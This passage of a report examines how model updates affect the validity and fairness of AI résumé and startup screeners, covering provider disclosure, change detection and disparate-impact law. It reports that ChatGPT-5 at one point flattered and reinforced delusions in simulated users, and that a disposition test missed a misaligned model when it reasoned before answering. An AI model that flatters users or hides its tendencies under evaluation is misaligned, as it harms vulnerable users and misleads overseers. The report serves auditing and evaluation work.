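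Only the OpenAI pair isolates the change of model, because Facchini tested both models on the same day. In the other three pairs, the two runs were a year apart, so changes in how providers serve their models could also explain any difference. The elite premium for the OpenAI pair nearly doubled in euros, but the difference was not significant after correction (*p* = 0.60). When Facchini corrected for all 36 comparisons across the four pairs, only DeepSeek's change in the elite premium remained significant.

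These comparisons used a single pitch, for an AI language-learning tool. In October 2026 Facchini added five more, for businesses ranging from delivery routing to second-hand children's clothes. The elite premium was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. For each of the other five models, the largest premium was 1.6 to 2.7 times the smallest. GPT-4.1's premium in 2025 was about 1.3 times its premium in 2026, so the premium varied more between startups than it did over a year under the same model identifier. Some of the variation between pitches may come from when the calls were made, because every model received the pitches in the same order.

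An auditor could have predicted from the 2025 results that the next models would favor elite founders, but not how strongly or at which step of the decision. Validity generalization for hiring tests has a similar limit. Facchini therefore proposes auditing a provider's successive models for shared tendencies like this one and repeating an audit whenever the model changes.

### Smaller cases

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a much larger change in results from a dated snapshot of GPT-4o. An agent tries different ways of answering, GPT-4o judges each answer against a standard one, and the agent comes to favor the styles that win. Liu measures how strongly the preferences the agent learns on one kind of task affect what it learns on another, and counts anything above 0.5 as strong. The average over eight repetitions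 was 1.18 in May 2026, but in June all eight repetitions gave exactly zero.

There are good reasons to doubt Liu's claim that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. On 27 June Liu tested the same snapshot through a different service and again found strong effects, averaging 1.25, which a lasting update would not explain. Eight exact zeros from a noisy process could also come from a technical fault, such as GPT-4o's verdicts never reaching the agent. Both original batches went through a third-party proxy, and *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) documents large differences in stability between companies serving the same nominal model. Liu's paper lists a replication through the official service as completed in one place and not attempted in another.

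The evidence for a reversal in ChatGPT-5 is better. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had one model play a suggestible user in 20-turn conversations with `gpt-5-chat-latest`, starting from 14 prompts about conspiracies, mania and similar themes. GPT-5 graded the replies. In August 2025, harmful behavior such as flattery and reinforcing delusions was about ten times as intense as helpful behavior such as pushing back or suggesting professional help. By early October, the helpful behavior outweighed the harmful. ChatGPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same over those two months, so a change in the test procedure is a less likely explanation. But the August figures came from an earlier benchmark, SpiralBench, and 14 prompts are a small sample.

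The identifier in that case is an alias for whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so it was never tied to a fixed model. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to respond better to people in distress, which is a likely cause of the change. If the October conversations took place after that date, Kirgis and colleagues may have measured a deliberate improvement. They could not have identified this cause from the conversations alone.

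They also found that ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the programming interface as in the chat window, so an audit of one doesn't cover a pipeline that uses the other. Deployers who use the programming interface can therefore learn less from the checks by Chishti and colleagues, who typed 25 coding prompts into the web interface of several Claude models and ran each prompt three to five times. Formatted data output changed more between models than database and login functions did. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, which Chishti and colleagues took as a hint of an unannounced infrastructure change.

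Chishti and colleagues concede that normal randomness could also produce such differences, and with so few runs it easily could. Suppose a model writes a passing function 90% of the time. In five runs a day, it will pass all five on about 59% of days and fail at least once on 41%. An unchanged model would therefore have a perfect day followed by a day with a failure in about one of every four pairs of consecutive days.

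### From changed answers to changed validity

None of these audits measures criterion-related validity. Facchini invented the startups, so they have no later success or failure to compare with the amounts the models offered.

A rough calculation suggests that the change in GPT-4.1's elite premium would have had little effect on validity anyway. When half the founders attended elite universities, a premium of *d* standard deviations corresponds to a correlation of

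*d* / √(*d*² + 4)

between elite education and the amount offered. That gives 0.23 for 2025 and 0.18 for 2026. Suppose elite education correlates 0.10 with a startup's later success, and the rest of the model's judgment predicts success as well as before. The smaller premium would then lower the correlation between amounts and success by no more than about 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.005. If elite education did not predict success at all, the smaller premium would slightly raise validity.

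A screening model's validity would depend mostly on how well it tells promising startups from weak ones. Facchini held the pitch fixed within each comparison to isolate the effect of the founder, so the audit could not measure this ability. A model update could make the funding decisions much worse while leaving the elite premium at 0.37, and a repeat of the audit would find no change.

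## How validity differs between models and employers in hiring

Researchers who study hiring have tested whether a model can tell strong applicants from weak ones. Some write pairs of résumés in which one applicant is deliberately made better, and others compare a model's judgments with those of recruiters. Very few track what happens to the people an employer hires, which is the only kind of evidence comparable to the screener's correlation of 0.30 with job performance.

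### Résumés with a known better candidate

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built pairs of résumés from 186 job advertisements. For each advertisement, language models listed the required and preferred qualifications and wrote a résumé that met exactly the required ones. Weaker versions left out one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions added preferred ones. In each of these pairs, the better candidate has every relevant qualification the other has and at least one more, so the right answer doesn't depend on which qualifications matter most. The researchers also made pairs of equally qualified candidates by having the same résumé reworded and adding names or awards that signal race and gender.

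Castleman and colleagues had nine models compare pairs of candidates and either pick the better one or abstain. They define "criterion validity" as the share of unequal pairs in which the model picks the better candidate, so abstaining on such a pair counts as a failure. "Discriminant validity" is the share of equal pairs in which the model abstains. Neither measure involves job performance, so their "criterion validity" is not what psychologists call criterion-related validity.

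When the candidates differed by one qualification, the share of correct picks ranged from 47% for Llama 3.3 70B to 90% for Claude Sonnet 4. When the candidates differed by three, the share ranged from 77% to 99%. The table gives the average across all three sizes of difference for six of the models.

| Model | Better candidate picked: software engineers | Nurse practitioners | Software engineers, real résumés | Abstained on equal pairs: software engineers |
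|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 93% | 92% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 90% | 87% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89% | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 84% | 81% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 78% | 66% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 59% | 43% | 96% |

The two Llama models have similar results in the first column but fail in different ways. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 26% of the pairs and picked the worse candidate in about 2%, while Llama 3.1 8B picked the worse candidate in about 14%. A screener that has to score everyone can't abstain, so some of the difference between models might disappear in practice.

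Which of two models is better can also depend on the job. Replacing Gemma 3 12B with Gemini 2.0 Flash would lose 7 percentage points on software engineers but gain 6 on nurse practitioners. On real software résumés, which the researchers adapted from a small set posted on Reddit, the swap would gain 9 points. Some models were also sensitive to the prompt's wording. When a person rephrased the prompt, Gemma's share on software engineers fell from 96% to 69%, while Claude's fell from 97% to 95%.

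These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four newer models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. Numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass/fail judgments did, and when the models chose between candidates, their choices depended on the order in which they saw them. The first result is encouraging for a screener that scores from 0 to 100, but the second suggests that results from comparing pairs of candidates may not carry over to scores.

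Constructed pairs can reveal that a new model has lost resolution but not that it weights criteria differently, which is a more serious limitation for anyone replacing a model. If a judge scores candidates by a weighted sum of criteria, an extra qualification raises the total whatever the positive weights are. A model that weights two criteria equally and one that weights them 80 to 20 could therefore both get every pair right and still select different candidates to interview.

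### Equal candidates, unequal selection

When Castleman and colleagues made the models choose between equally qualified candidates, most selected some demographic groups more often than others. The models selected White men least often, and the disparity did not reliably shrink in more capable models. Claude Sonnet 4, the most accurate when one candidate was better qualified, still selected groups at unequal rates, while GPT-5's rates were nearly equal. The researchers suggest that training against bias may have overcorrected, but their experiment doesn't test that explanation.

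A model can pick the better candidate almost every time and still select groups unequally, because the disparity comes from how it chooses between equally qualified candidates. In the résumé screener, the old model gave 160 interviews to group A and 140 to group B. Suppose 42 of those 300 interviews each came down to two equally qualified applicants, one from each group, and the old model picked 21 from each group. If the new model picks the group A applicant in 28 of those pairs, the totals become 167 and 133, and the ratio of selection rates falls just below four-fifths, even though the new model never picked a weaker candidate over a stronger one in these pairs.

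Ties between applicants are probably common near the cutoff of a large pool, so an employer can't infer from a new model's accuracy that adverse impact will stay the same. Adverse impact also depends on whether the model is allowed to abstain. For software engineering jobs, some models favored Black candidates when they had to choose, but White candidates had the higher selection rate when models could abstain.

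### Repeated scores from thirteen chatbot versions

Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, gave 13 versions of eight free chatbots three invented résumés, each for a different job in finance, human resources or fraud prevention, and asked them to rate each one from 1 to 100. Five of the chatbots had both a "fast" version and a "slow" one that reasons for longer. Three experienced recruiters agreed that the finance candidate was the best fit for the job and the fraud prevention candidate the worst. Webster varied the candidates' names and ran three trials in fresh chat sessions.

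The intraclass correlation in the table measures reliability. It approaches 1 when repeated scores for the same résumé differ little compared with the differences between résumés. Rank stability is the average rank correlation between trials. The ratings are for résumés without names.

| Rater | Finance | HR | Fraud | Intraclass correlation | Rank stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 76 | 55 | 33 | | |
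| ChatGPT, fast | 92 | 83 | 66 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| ChatGPT, slow | 92 | 68 | 43 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Gemini, fast | 92 | 84 | 63 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Gemini, slow | 95 | 77 | 33 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| LeChat, slow | 92 | 83 | 89 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Grok, fast | 92 | 92 | 92 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Changing from the fast to the slow version of ChatGPT lowered the HR candidate's average from 83 to 68, so an employer with an interview cutoff of 70 would have rejected a candidate who passed with the fast version. Gemini's slow version rated the fraud candidate 29 points lower than its fast version, but LeChat's slow version rated the same candidate 10 points higher, so an employer can't assume that a version that reasons for longer is stricter.

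Grok gave the unnamed résumés 92 every time, yet it has the worst reliability in the table because an intraclass correlation can be low when scores barely differ between candidates. Grok also looked fair in the bias test because it gave nearly everyone the same score. For the HR job, it gave the HR and fraud candidates 92 and the finance candidate 89. It also gave 92 to a restaurant worker's application for a finance director job when the résumé was full of irrelevant financial jargon, but 15 to a similar résumé without the jargon. ChatGPT's fast version gave both résumés low scores.

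Ten of the 13 versions have a reliability of 0.75 or above, but the figures come from three very different résumés, which are much easier to rank consistently than 1,000 applicants for one job. ChatGPT's slow version had a typical error of 7.5 points. If the screener's scores have a standard deviation of 12, that version's reliability is 1 − 7.5²/12², or 0.61, instead of the 0.82 found with the three résumés. The fast version's error of 2.5 points still gives 0.96. If both versions' underlying judgments were equally valid, changing from fast to slow would lower the scores' correlation with job performance from 0.30 to about 0.24.

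Webster also found a statistically significant trend in ratings across the three trials for 13 of 39 combinations of version and résumé, when chance would produce about two. The cause could be a change by the provider or something about the sessions, and Webster's design can't show which. Because Webster tested only consumer chatbots, the figures are better evidence that versions differ than of how reliable any employer's screener is.

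### One assessment, three employers

*Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026) studies whether machine-learned scores that are valid in one setting remain valid in another, which is known as the transport problem. A Mexican hiring platform gives applicants for low-skill service jobs the same 42 questions on seven traits, such as collaboration and emotional control. The paper uses answers from 8,119 workers at three large companies, along with whether each worker stayed longer than 90 days. Firm A sells consumer products, Firm B runs coffeehouses, and Firm C sells clothing. All these workers joined before their company used the assessment for screening, so their scores could not have influenced who got hired.

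For each firm, Alidaee and colleagues trained a separate model to predict retention from the answers. (These are not the models the platform deployed, which were unavailable to them.) They call an ordering of applicants portable if a single score *s*(*x*) exists such that the chance of staying at firm *f* is

*m*<sub>*f*</sub>(*x*) = *h*<sub>*f*</sub>(*s*(*x*)),

where *x* is an applicant's answers and *h*<sub>*f*</sub> always rises with *s*. Firms may differ in how many people stay, but an applicant who ranks above another at one firm must do so at every firm.

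The next table gives the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen worker who stayed above one who left. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Model trained on | Tested at Firm A | Tested at Firm B | Tested at Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 0.855 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| Firm B | 0.485 | 0.891 | 0.473 |
| Firm C | 0.494 | 0.514 | 0.914 |

Each model worked well at its own firm but was useless at the other two. When all three scored the same 172,242 later applications, their rankings correlated at −0.07 to −0.11. Models trained on separate halves of one firm's workers correlated at 0.38 to 0.45, so small samples explain only part of the disagreement. When the researchers shuffled the firm labels and retrained the models, the average correlation was 0.26, compared with −0.08 with the real labels.

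This failure is much worse than validity generalization would lead an employer to expect, but there are reasons to be cautious about the own-firm results. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, they are equivalent to correlations of roughly 0.58 to 0.69 with retention, far above the 0.42 that Sackett and colleagues estimated for structured interviews, though for a different outcome. A simple logistic regression on the same answers scored only 0.53 to 0.58 on the table's scale. The flexible models may have scored higher because the relation between answers and retention is complicated, or because they learned something peculiar to each firm's records, such as near-duplicate applications. Random splits of the same data can't rule out the second explanation. A test on later hires would be more convincing.

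The jobs also differ. Section 7B of the federal guidelines would require a job analysis before a coffeehouse could rely on a delivery company's validity study. But Firms B and C both hire mainly for shops, and their models transferred no better to each other.

Unlike these models, a language model that applies a rubric hasn't learned from one employer's staff records, so its scores may carry over better to other employers. But no fixed score can work everywhere if the same trait helps at one firm and hurts at another, and there is some evidence that this happens. Among applicants in the middle of the range on emotional control, the change in retention associated with a higher score was 8 to 10 percentage points less favorable at Firm B than at Firm C.

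Suppose a vendor tells the employer in the screener example that the new model's scores correlated 0.35 with performance at another company. The employer has studied only the old model, and the vendor tested the new one at a different workplace. Even if the vendor had tested both models elsewhere, it could show only that the new one was better there. The ranking of Gemma and Gemini reversed between software engineers and nurses on a test with constructed answers, and results on such a test should transfer between jobs more easily than predictions of performance.

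### The missing study of job outcomes

Evidence that an AI agrees with human raters is easier to collect than evidence of how well candidates later perform at work. In *Better Together* (2025), which reports experiments with AI interviews for junior technical roles, an independent expert scored 60 recorded interviews and agreed with the AI on 96.1% of skill classifications. Five months later, 41% of shortlisted candidates in the AI-interview group reported a new job, compared with 21% of those who had failed the interview. Getting a job is a real outcome, but it depends on what employers thought of the candidates and doesn't show how well they worked. Zhao and Wei warn that agreement with recruiters doesn't necessarily show that the AI is right, since recruiters disagree with one another and may repeat past inequities.

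Retention is closer to what an employer wants, though people also stay in jobs they do badly. Mukundan and colleagues use a retention forecast as their hiring example and point out that the forecast's success among people already hired doesn't show how well it works for all applicants. It also doesn't show that a low score means poor diligence, as a manager might assume.

Few validation studies are published. An investigation cited by Castleman and colleagues found that only one of 18 vendors of algorithmic hiring assessments had published validation studies of its models. A brief search of preprints found no study that measured a real selection system's correlation with job outcomes before and after its model changed, although one may exist in a journal or a vendor's files.

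Without such a study, we don't know whether a typical upgrade raises or lowers a screener's validity, or how much validity varies between models used for the same job. The standard deviation of 0.08 in the earlier example of generalizing across models was invented, and there seems to be no measured figure to replace it. We also don't know whether a model that improves on constructed pairs, or agrees more with recruiters, predicts job performance better.

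Sample size is part of the difficulty. An employer comparing people hired before and after a swap would need about 1,400 hires under each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in validity from 0.30 to 0.20. At 100 hires a year, that would take 14 years per model, far longer than providers keep a model available. If both models instead scored the same past hires, and their scores correlated 0.73 among those people, about 400 hires would be enough. However, this comparison would tend to make the new model look better relative to the old one than it is, because the employer chose these hires using the old model's scores, which narrowed the range of those scores more than the range of the new model's.

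## Whether deployers are told of a change or can detect it

A deployer can learn of a model change from the provider's announcement or from the model's answers. Two document studies from 2026 examined how far deployers can rely on announcements.

### What providers disclose

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven hosts, which mainly serve other companies' models. The 29 questions cover topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement notices and the link between published safety tests and the model on offer. One person did the scoring, using public documents, terms of service and standard API responses. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, but nobody independently scored the companies a second time.

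The nine companies averaged 44% of the available points.

| Practice | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Put a version or date in model names | 9 |
| Keep a public changelog | 8 |
| Publish quantitative safety results | 7 |
| Document model names that customers can pin | 5 |
| List which snapshot each alias currently returns | 2 |
| Name the exact snapshot they tested for safety | 1 |
| Let outsiders verify that the served model is the tested one | 0 |

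Changelogs recorded new models and prices more reliably than changes in the behavior of existing models. DeepSeek's changelog did record changes to the model behind its alias `deepseek-chat`, listing ten releases in 19 months. Deployers could have followed these changes by reading the changelog, but not by checking the model name in their own code, which stayed the same.

The zero in the last row reflects a strict standard. Abraham and Bucknall gave Anthropic no credit for naming the snapshot it tested, because outsiders can't check that the deployed weights, system prompt and safety filters are the same. A customer that trusts Anthropic's model names can still match a model to its safety report. OpenAI's customers can't do this with the GPT-5 safety report, because it uses the names `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while they request dated snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. An employer's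 validation file has the same flaw if it records only that the screener used "GPT-5".

Six of the nine companies also have terms of service that could discourage outside testing. Cohere's terms explicitly forbid benchmarking. The other five restrict building competing products with their models, but an employer testing its own résumé screener seems unlikely to be doing that.

### Notice periods and contracts

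Facchini, who ran the repeated audits of startup funding decisions, also studied what providers promise when they change or retire a model. The sample consists of 43 passages from the documentation, policies and contracts of five providers and the host Together AI, all accessed on 29 October 2026. Each passage received one of seven codes:

- notice periods
- what a model name promises
- changes in how a provider serves the same model
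- a different model under the same name
- dated events such as retirements
- contract terms
- default settings that differ between versions or platforms

Facchini coded every passage alone, with help from a language model, so there is no measure of agreement between coders. The published coding table lets readers check each decision against its source.

The minimum notice for generally available models ranges from none to six months. The last column shows how many people would apply during the notice period to the employer with 1,000 applicants a year.

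| Provider or host | Minimum notice | Applicants in that time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 500 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 500 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | about 160 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for redirects | about 40 to 60, or 8 |
| Google | None stated for stable models | |

Facchini could compare promised and actual notice in only two cases, and in both the provider gave less notice than it had promised. Mistral gave three months' notice instead of six for one version of Mistral Large. OpenAI announced the January 2027 shutdown of its GPT-4.1 snapshot on 14 October 2026, also three months ahead. OpenAI gave no reason, although its policy allows exceptions for safety or compliance. A user on OpenAI's community forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice".

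A customer would have little contractual basis for such a complaint. None of the contracts Facchini examined guarantees that a model will stay stable or that the provider will announce changes. Anthropic's 60-day notice period appears in its documentation but not in its commercial terms, and a provider can edit its documentation at any time. Customers can leave, but they have no right to keep using the model they validated.

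Anthropic emails notices to affected customers, according to its *Model Deprecations*, and OpenAI does the same. But if an employer buys its screener from a software vendor, the notice goes to the vendor, which may not pass it on.

Some hosts give much longer notice. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, and its *model retirements* sets the retirement date of a generally available model at 18 months after launch. An employer that adopts a model at launch therefore knows when it will have to replace the model, unless a security or compliance problem forces an earlier retirement. Even 18 months is short for a study of job performance. If the employer hires 100 people a year and rates them a year after hiring, it will have ratings for only about 50 hires when the model retires. Switching to Azure also changes the pipeline because, as Abraham and Bucknall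 point out, Microsoft by default applies content filters that OpenAI's own service lacks.

### The substitution behind `gemini-3.7-flash`

Google's changelog records that in October it redirected `gemini-3.7-flash` to `gemini-3.8-flash`, so requests using the old name continued to succeed. Facchini notes that providers disclose such changes on their websites and not in the model's responses, where an auditor would need the information.

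The redirect also forced Facchini to leave Google out of the five-week comparison of unchanged identifiers. The September audit had used the older model, but by the October repeat, requests using that model's name went to the newer one. An employer unaware of the redirect might have run the same comparison and mistaken the difference between two models for random variation in one.

### What a dated snapshot leaves open

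A dated snapshot protects against this kind of substitution while the provider keeps it available, but it doesn't guarantee identical answers. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, written around the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, described models with the same snapshot date as identical on all platforms and unchanging. The company now promises only that the weights are fixed. According to Facchini, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with the same weights but a new safety filter.

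Infrastructure changes can do more damage than a new filter. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). Pinning a model snapshot would not have helped, because the bugs were outside the model's weights.

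OpenAI used to include a code with each response, called the system fingerprint, which identified the configuration that produced the response and so gave customers partial warning of changes. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes over two months by sending the same prompt with the same settings each time. Each of the four dated snapshots in their sample returned between 37 and 163 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 19% of any snapshot's responses.

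Ristea and Mavroudis are surely right that the code cannot serve as a stable reference. But their data don't show that the model's answers changed 163 times, because OpenAI never published exactly what the code means, and many of the configurations may have given practically the same answers. An employer that revalidated its screener whenever the code changed would have to do so continually. OpenAI has since deprecated the field and left it out of its newer interface.

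### Detecting a change from the answers

Without a reliable label, the deployer has to compare answers. Most black-box tests, which need no access to the model's internals, follow the same steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts and settings.
2. Collect several answers to each prompt while the model is in its validated state, and save them.
3. Collect new answers later, with the same prompts and settings.
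4. Measure the distance between the old and new distributions of answers.
5. Compare that distance with the distances between batches from the same version, and raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, 95% of them.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a distance based on how similar pairs of answers are:

distance = similarity within old + similarity within new − 2 × similarity between old and new.

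For example, a prompt might ask for a yes or no about one résumé, with the old model answering yes 70% of the time and the new one 50%. Two old answers agree with probability 0.58, two new ones with probability 0.50, and one of each also with probability 0.50. The distance is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50, or 0.08. That would be hard to detect with ten answers from each version, because two batches of ten from the unchanged model would have an average distance of 0.084 when calculated from the observed percentages. The test therefore needs a threshold based on same-version variation, and it combines many prompts.

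For longer texts, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers contain the same token (a word or piece of a word). They tested the method on five open-weight models, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, its median detection rate was 77.4% for versions they had watermarked or quantized (stored with less precise weights to save money). They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (points of access to a model) through which nine companies served Meta's Llama models in 2024. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

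Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found much lower detection rates. For smaller models quantized to 8 bits, the same kind of test detected the change less than 20% of the time, and often no more than the 5% expected from false alarms. Text classifiers distinguished quantized models from the originals no better than chance. The test could detect a larger substitute model, but the detection rate fell to about the false-alarm rate when only 20% of the answers came from the substitute. Anthropic's 2025 bugs affected less than 20% of requests, so this kind of test might have missed them unless the faulty answers were very different from normal ones.

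Exact matching can instead flag a change when the model is the same. Cai and colleagues compared several services with a local copy, with the models set to always pick the most likely token. Across 100 prompts, the outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software. *KBF* (2026), a paper on identifying models from the limits of their knowledge, reports that model equality testing can also react to changes in deployment. An alarm may therefore mean that the provider has moved the same weights to different machines.

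Chauvin and colleagues exploit this kind of sensitivity. They look for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in a model's answer. With randomness set to its minimum, even a tiny change in the weights can make the model start with the same one of the two every time. The method needs 50 reference answers to each of five prompts, then three new answers per prompt for each check. It scored 0.90 on a test set of deliberately altered models, where guessing would score 0.5, and 0.87 on models that had received a single step of extra training. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

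Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 inexpensive endpoints for 23 days and found persistent changes in eight. One change matched a public notice that Together AI had redirected a small Mistral model to a different model. Most of the others have no such confirmation. Large providers' dated snapshots may change less often. In a larger survey, the method found no suitable prompts for about a fifth of the endpoints, and it can't work cheaply where a provider hides the start of a model's reasoning.

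Frequent checks produce many false alarms unless the method accounts for repeated testing. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an employer that tested an unchanged model every day would get about 18 false alarms a year. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* avoids this by accumulating evidence across checks, using a statistic that remains valid whenever the auditor looks at the results or stops testing.

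### The smallest change a test can resolve

A report that a model "has not changed" means little unless it states how large a change the test could have missed. In October 2026, Kaplan built a test that provides this figure for a model's disposition, its stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting human oversight. The test asks 30 questions about a tendency, each in six wordings. Another model labels the answers as aligned or not, and the result is the change in the percentage of aligned answers. Kaplan tried the test on two small open-weight models.

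To calibrate the instrument, Kaplan first ran a null test in which each version of a model answered every question twice. On the questions about self-interest, the two rounds differed significantly for 2 of 40 versions, the number expected by chance at the 5% level. Kaplan then trained models on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all, to test the instrument on changes of known strength. Relabeling the same answers showed that the labeling model caused only 2% to 16% of the variability in comparisons, so asking more questions would improve precision more than using a better labeler.

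The smallest change that the instrument detects 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. At best, this was about 3 percentage points, for a model that nearly always gave the aligned answer. It was about 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more, and 11 to 23 points on a separate set of 35 harmful requests. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions. Moving a model to a different server can also look like a small drift, because measurements of the same unmodified model differed by up to 3 points between servers.

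Test settings can hide a much larger change. One model trained on advice that was 75% harmful looked unchanged on the self-interest questions as long as it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, it gave aligned answers 30 percentage points less often than a model trained only on correct advice. An employer that runs its screener with little or no reasoning should test it that way. Kaplan induced all of these changes by training small models, so the study doesn't measure how much drift ordinary provider updates cause.

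The same arithmetic applies to the résumé screener. Suppose the employer saved 100 résumés with their old scores and now scores each again once. With a standard deviation of 12 points and a reliability of 0.80, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.76 from random error. The employer could reliably detect an average shift of about 2.1 points, provided the shift is much the same for every résumé. Such a shift would matter to an employer with a fixed cutoff but not to one that interviews the top 300, because the ranking would stay much the same.

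### Validity after an alarm, and without one

A sensitive detector finds many changes that don't affect hiring. A model that starts its explanations with a different word will fail an equality test even if it gives every applicant the same score. In the endpoint audits by Gao and colleagues, the distance between two versions explained only 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed on programming tasks. Some pairs gave very different answers but were nearly equal in accuracy, often because both versions were wrong in different ways. A detected change may even be an improvement, as it probably was for Gemma.

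An alarm means that the old validity study may describe a different procedure from the one now in use. It cannot show whether the correlation with job performance has fallen from 0.30 to 0.20, risen to 0.40 or stayed the same, because no detector uses performance data. Finding that out requires testing whether the changed model is acceptable.

When a test raises no alarm, that is weaker evidence of an unchanged model than it seems, partly because detection rates are low and partly because the test may not include the affected cases. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers of model access, warns that passing an equality test doesn't certify faithful service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. Suppose an update makes the screener harsher on résumés with a career gap, which 4% of applicants have. If the employer monitors it with 25 randomly chosen résumés,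 there is a 36% chance that none has a gap, and then rerunning those résumés won't reveal the change, however many times the employer does it. With 100 résumés, the chance falls below 2%. General-purpose prompts, such as requests to continue a Wikipedia paragraph, might never reveal the change.

Even if the model is proven identical, the pipeline could still have lost validity because the prompt, the applicants or the job changed.

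### Weights on the deployer's own machines

An employer that runs published weights on its own machines doesn't depend on notices of changes, and it can restore the old version to compare with a new one. It can also record a content hash, a short code computed from the files, and use it to check directly that they haven't changed instead of inferring this from the model's answers.

The answers can still vary slightly. Cai and colleagues found that a model's word probabilities differed somewhat between versions of the software running it and between two types of Nvidia chip. The employer should therefore keep the software, numerical precision and hardware the same, along with the weights, or repeat the comparison when it changes any of them.

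Deployers who rent an open-weight model from a host give up much of this control. The 11 deviating endpoints that Gao and colleagues found all served models with published weights. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it stores each model's weights. Replicate offered the strongest identification, labeling each deployment with a content hash and keeping old versions available.

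Providers of closed models could offer something similar without publishing their weights. In a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware signs a statement of which weights and software produced an answer. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model this way with 64 simultaneous requests, it processed about 3% less text per second. The provider has to cooperate, though, and Ristea and Mavroudis point out that commercial AI services don't yet have the system needed to manage the signing keys.

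## What laws and regulators require after a change

Few of the rules that apply to employers mention model changes. Most require action when something else happens, such as a gap opening between groups' selection rates or a year passing since the last audit.

### The Uniform Guidelines after June 2026

The 1978 guidelines interpret Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, the Supreme Court has read Title VII as covering disparate impact, which is harm to a group from a practice that looks neutral. Congress wrote the current procedure for deciding these claims into the statute in 1991. An applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".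 If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The guidelines mainly concern the employer's part of this procedure, and they make validation the usual way to show that a practice is job-related. Adverse impact, rather than a change of model, triggers the need for validity evidence, so a swap that halves the résumé screener's validity but leaves its selection rates unchanged creates no duty under the guidelines.

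The Justice Department rejected this framework in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026). The Office argues that disparate-impact liability is lawful only as a way to uncover practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. On its reading, an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and a selection procedure counts as job-related if it has any plausible connection to the job. The Office also says applicants must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that their proposed alternative would work just as well for the employer, including on cost.

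The Office argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers to avoid them by making decisions based on race, which the Constitution bars the government from encouraging. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which had to either keep the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better and risk a lawsuit, or throw them out because of the candidates' race. The Office also objects to the burden of validation, counting 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 25 for construct evidence and 19 for content evidence. Employers without adverse impact are exempt, but the Office says an employer often can't know whether it is exempt until it studies its results by group.

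Former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, published a rebuttal on 1 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they argue that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination, since its text has always prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They criticize the Office for relying on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined, and for offering no evidence that the established rule pushes employers into race-based decisions. They also warn that the opinion would let employers adopt AI screening tools without validating them against job requirements.

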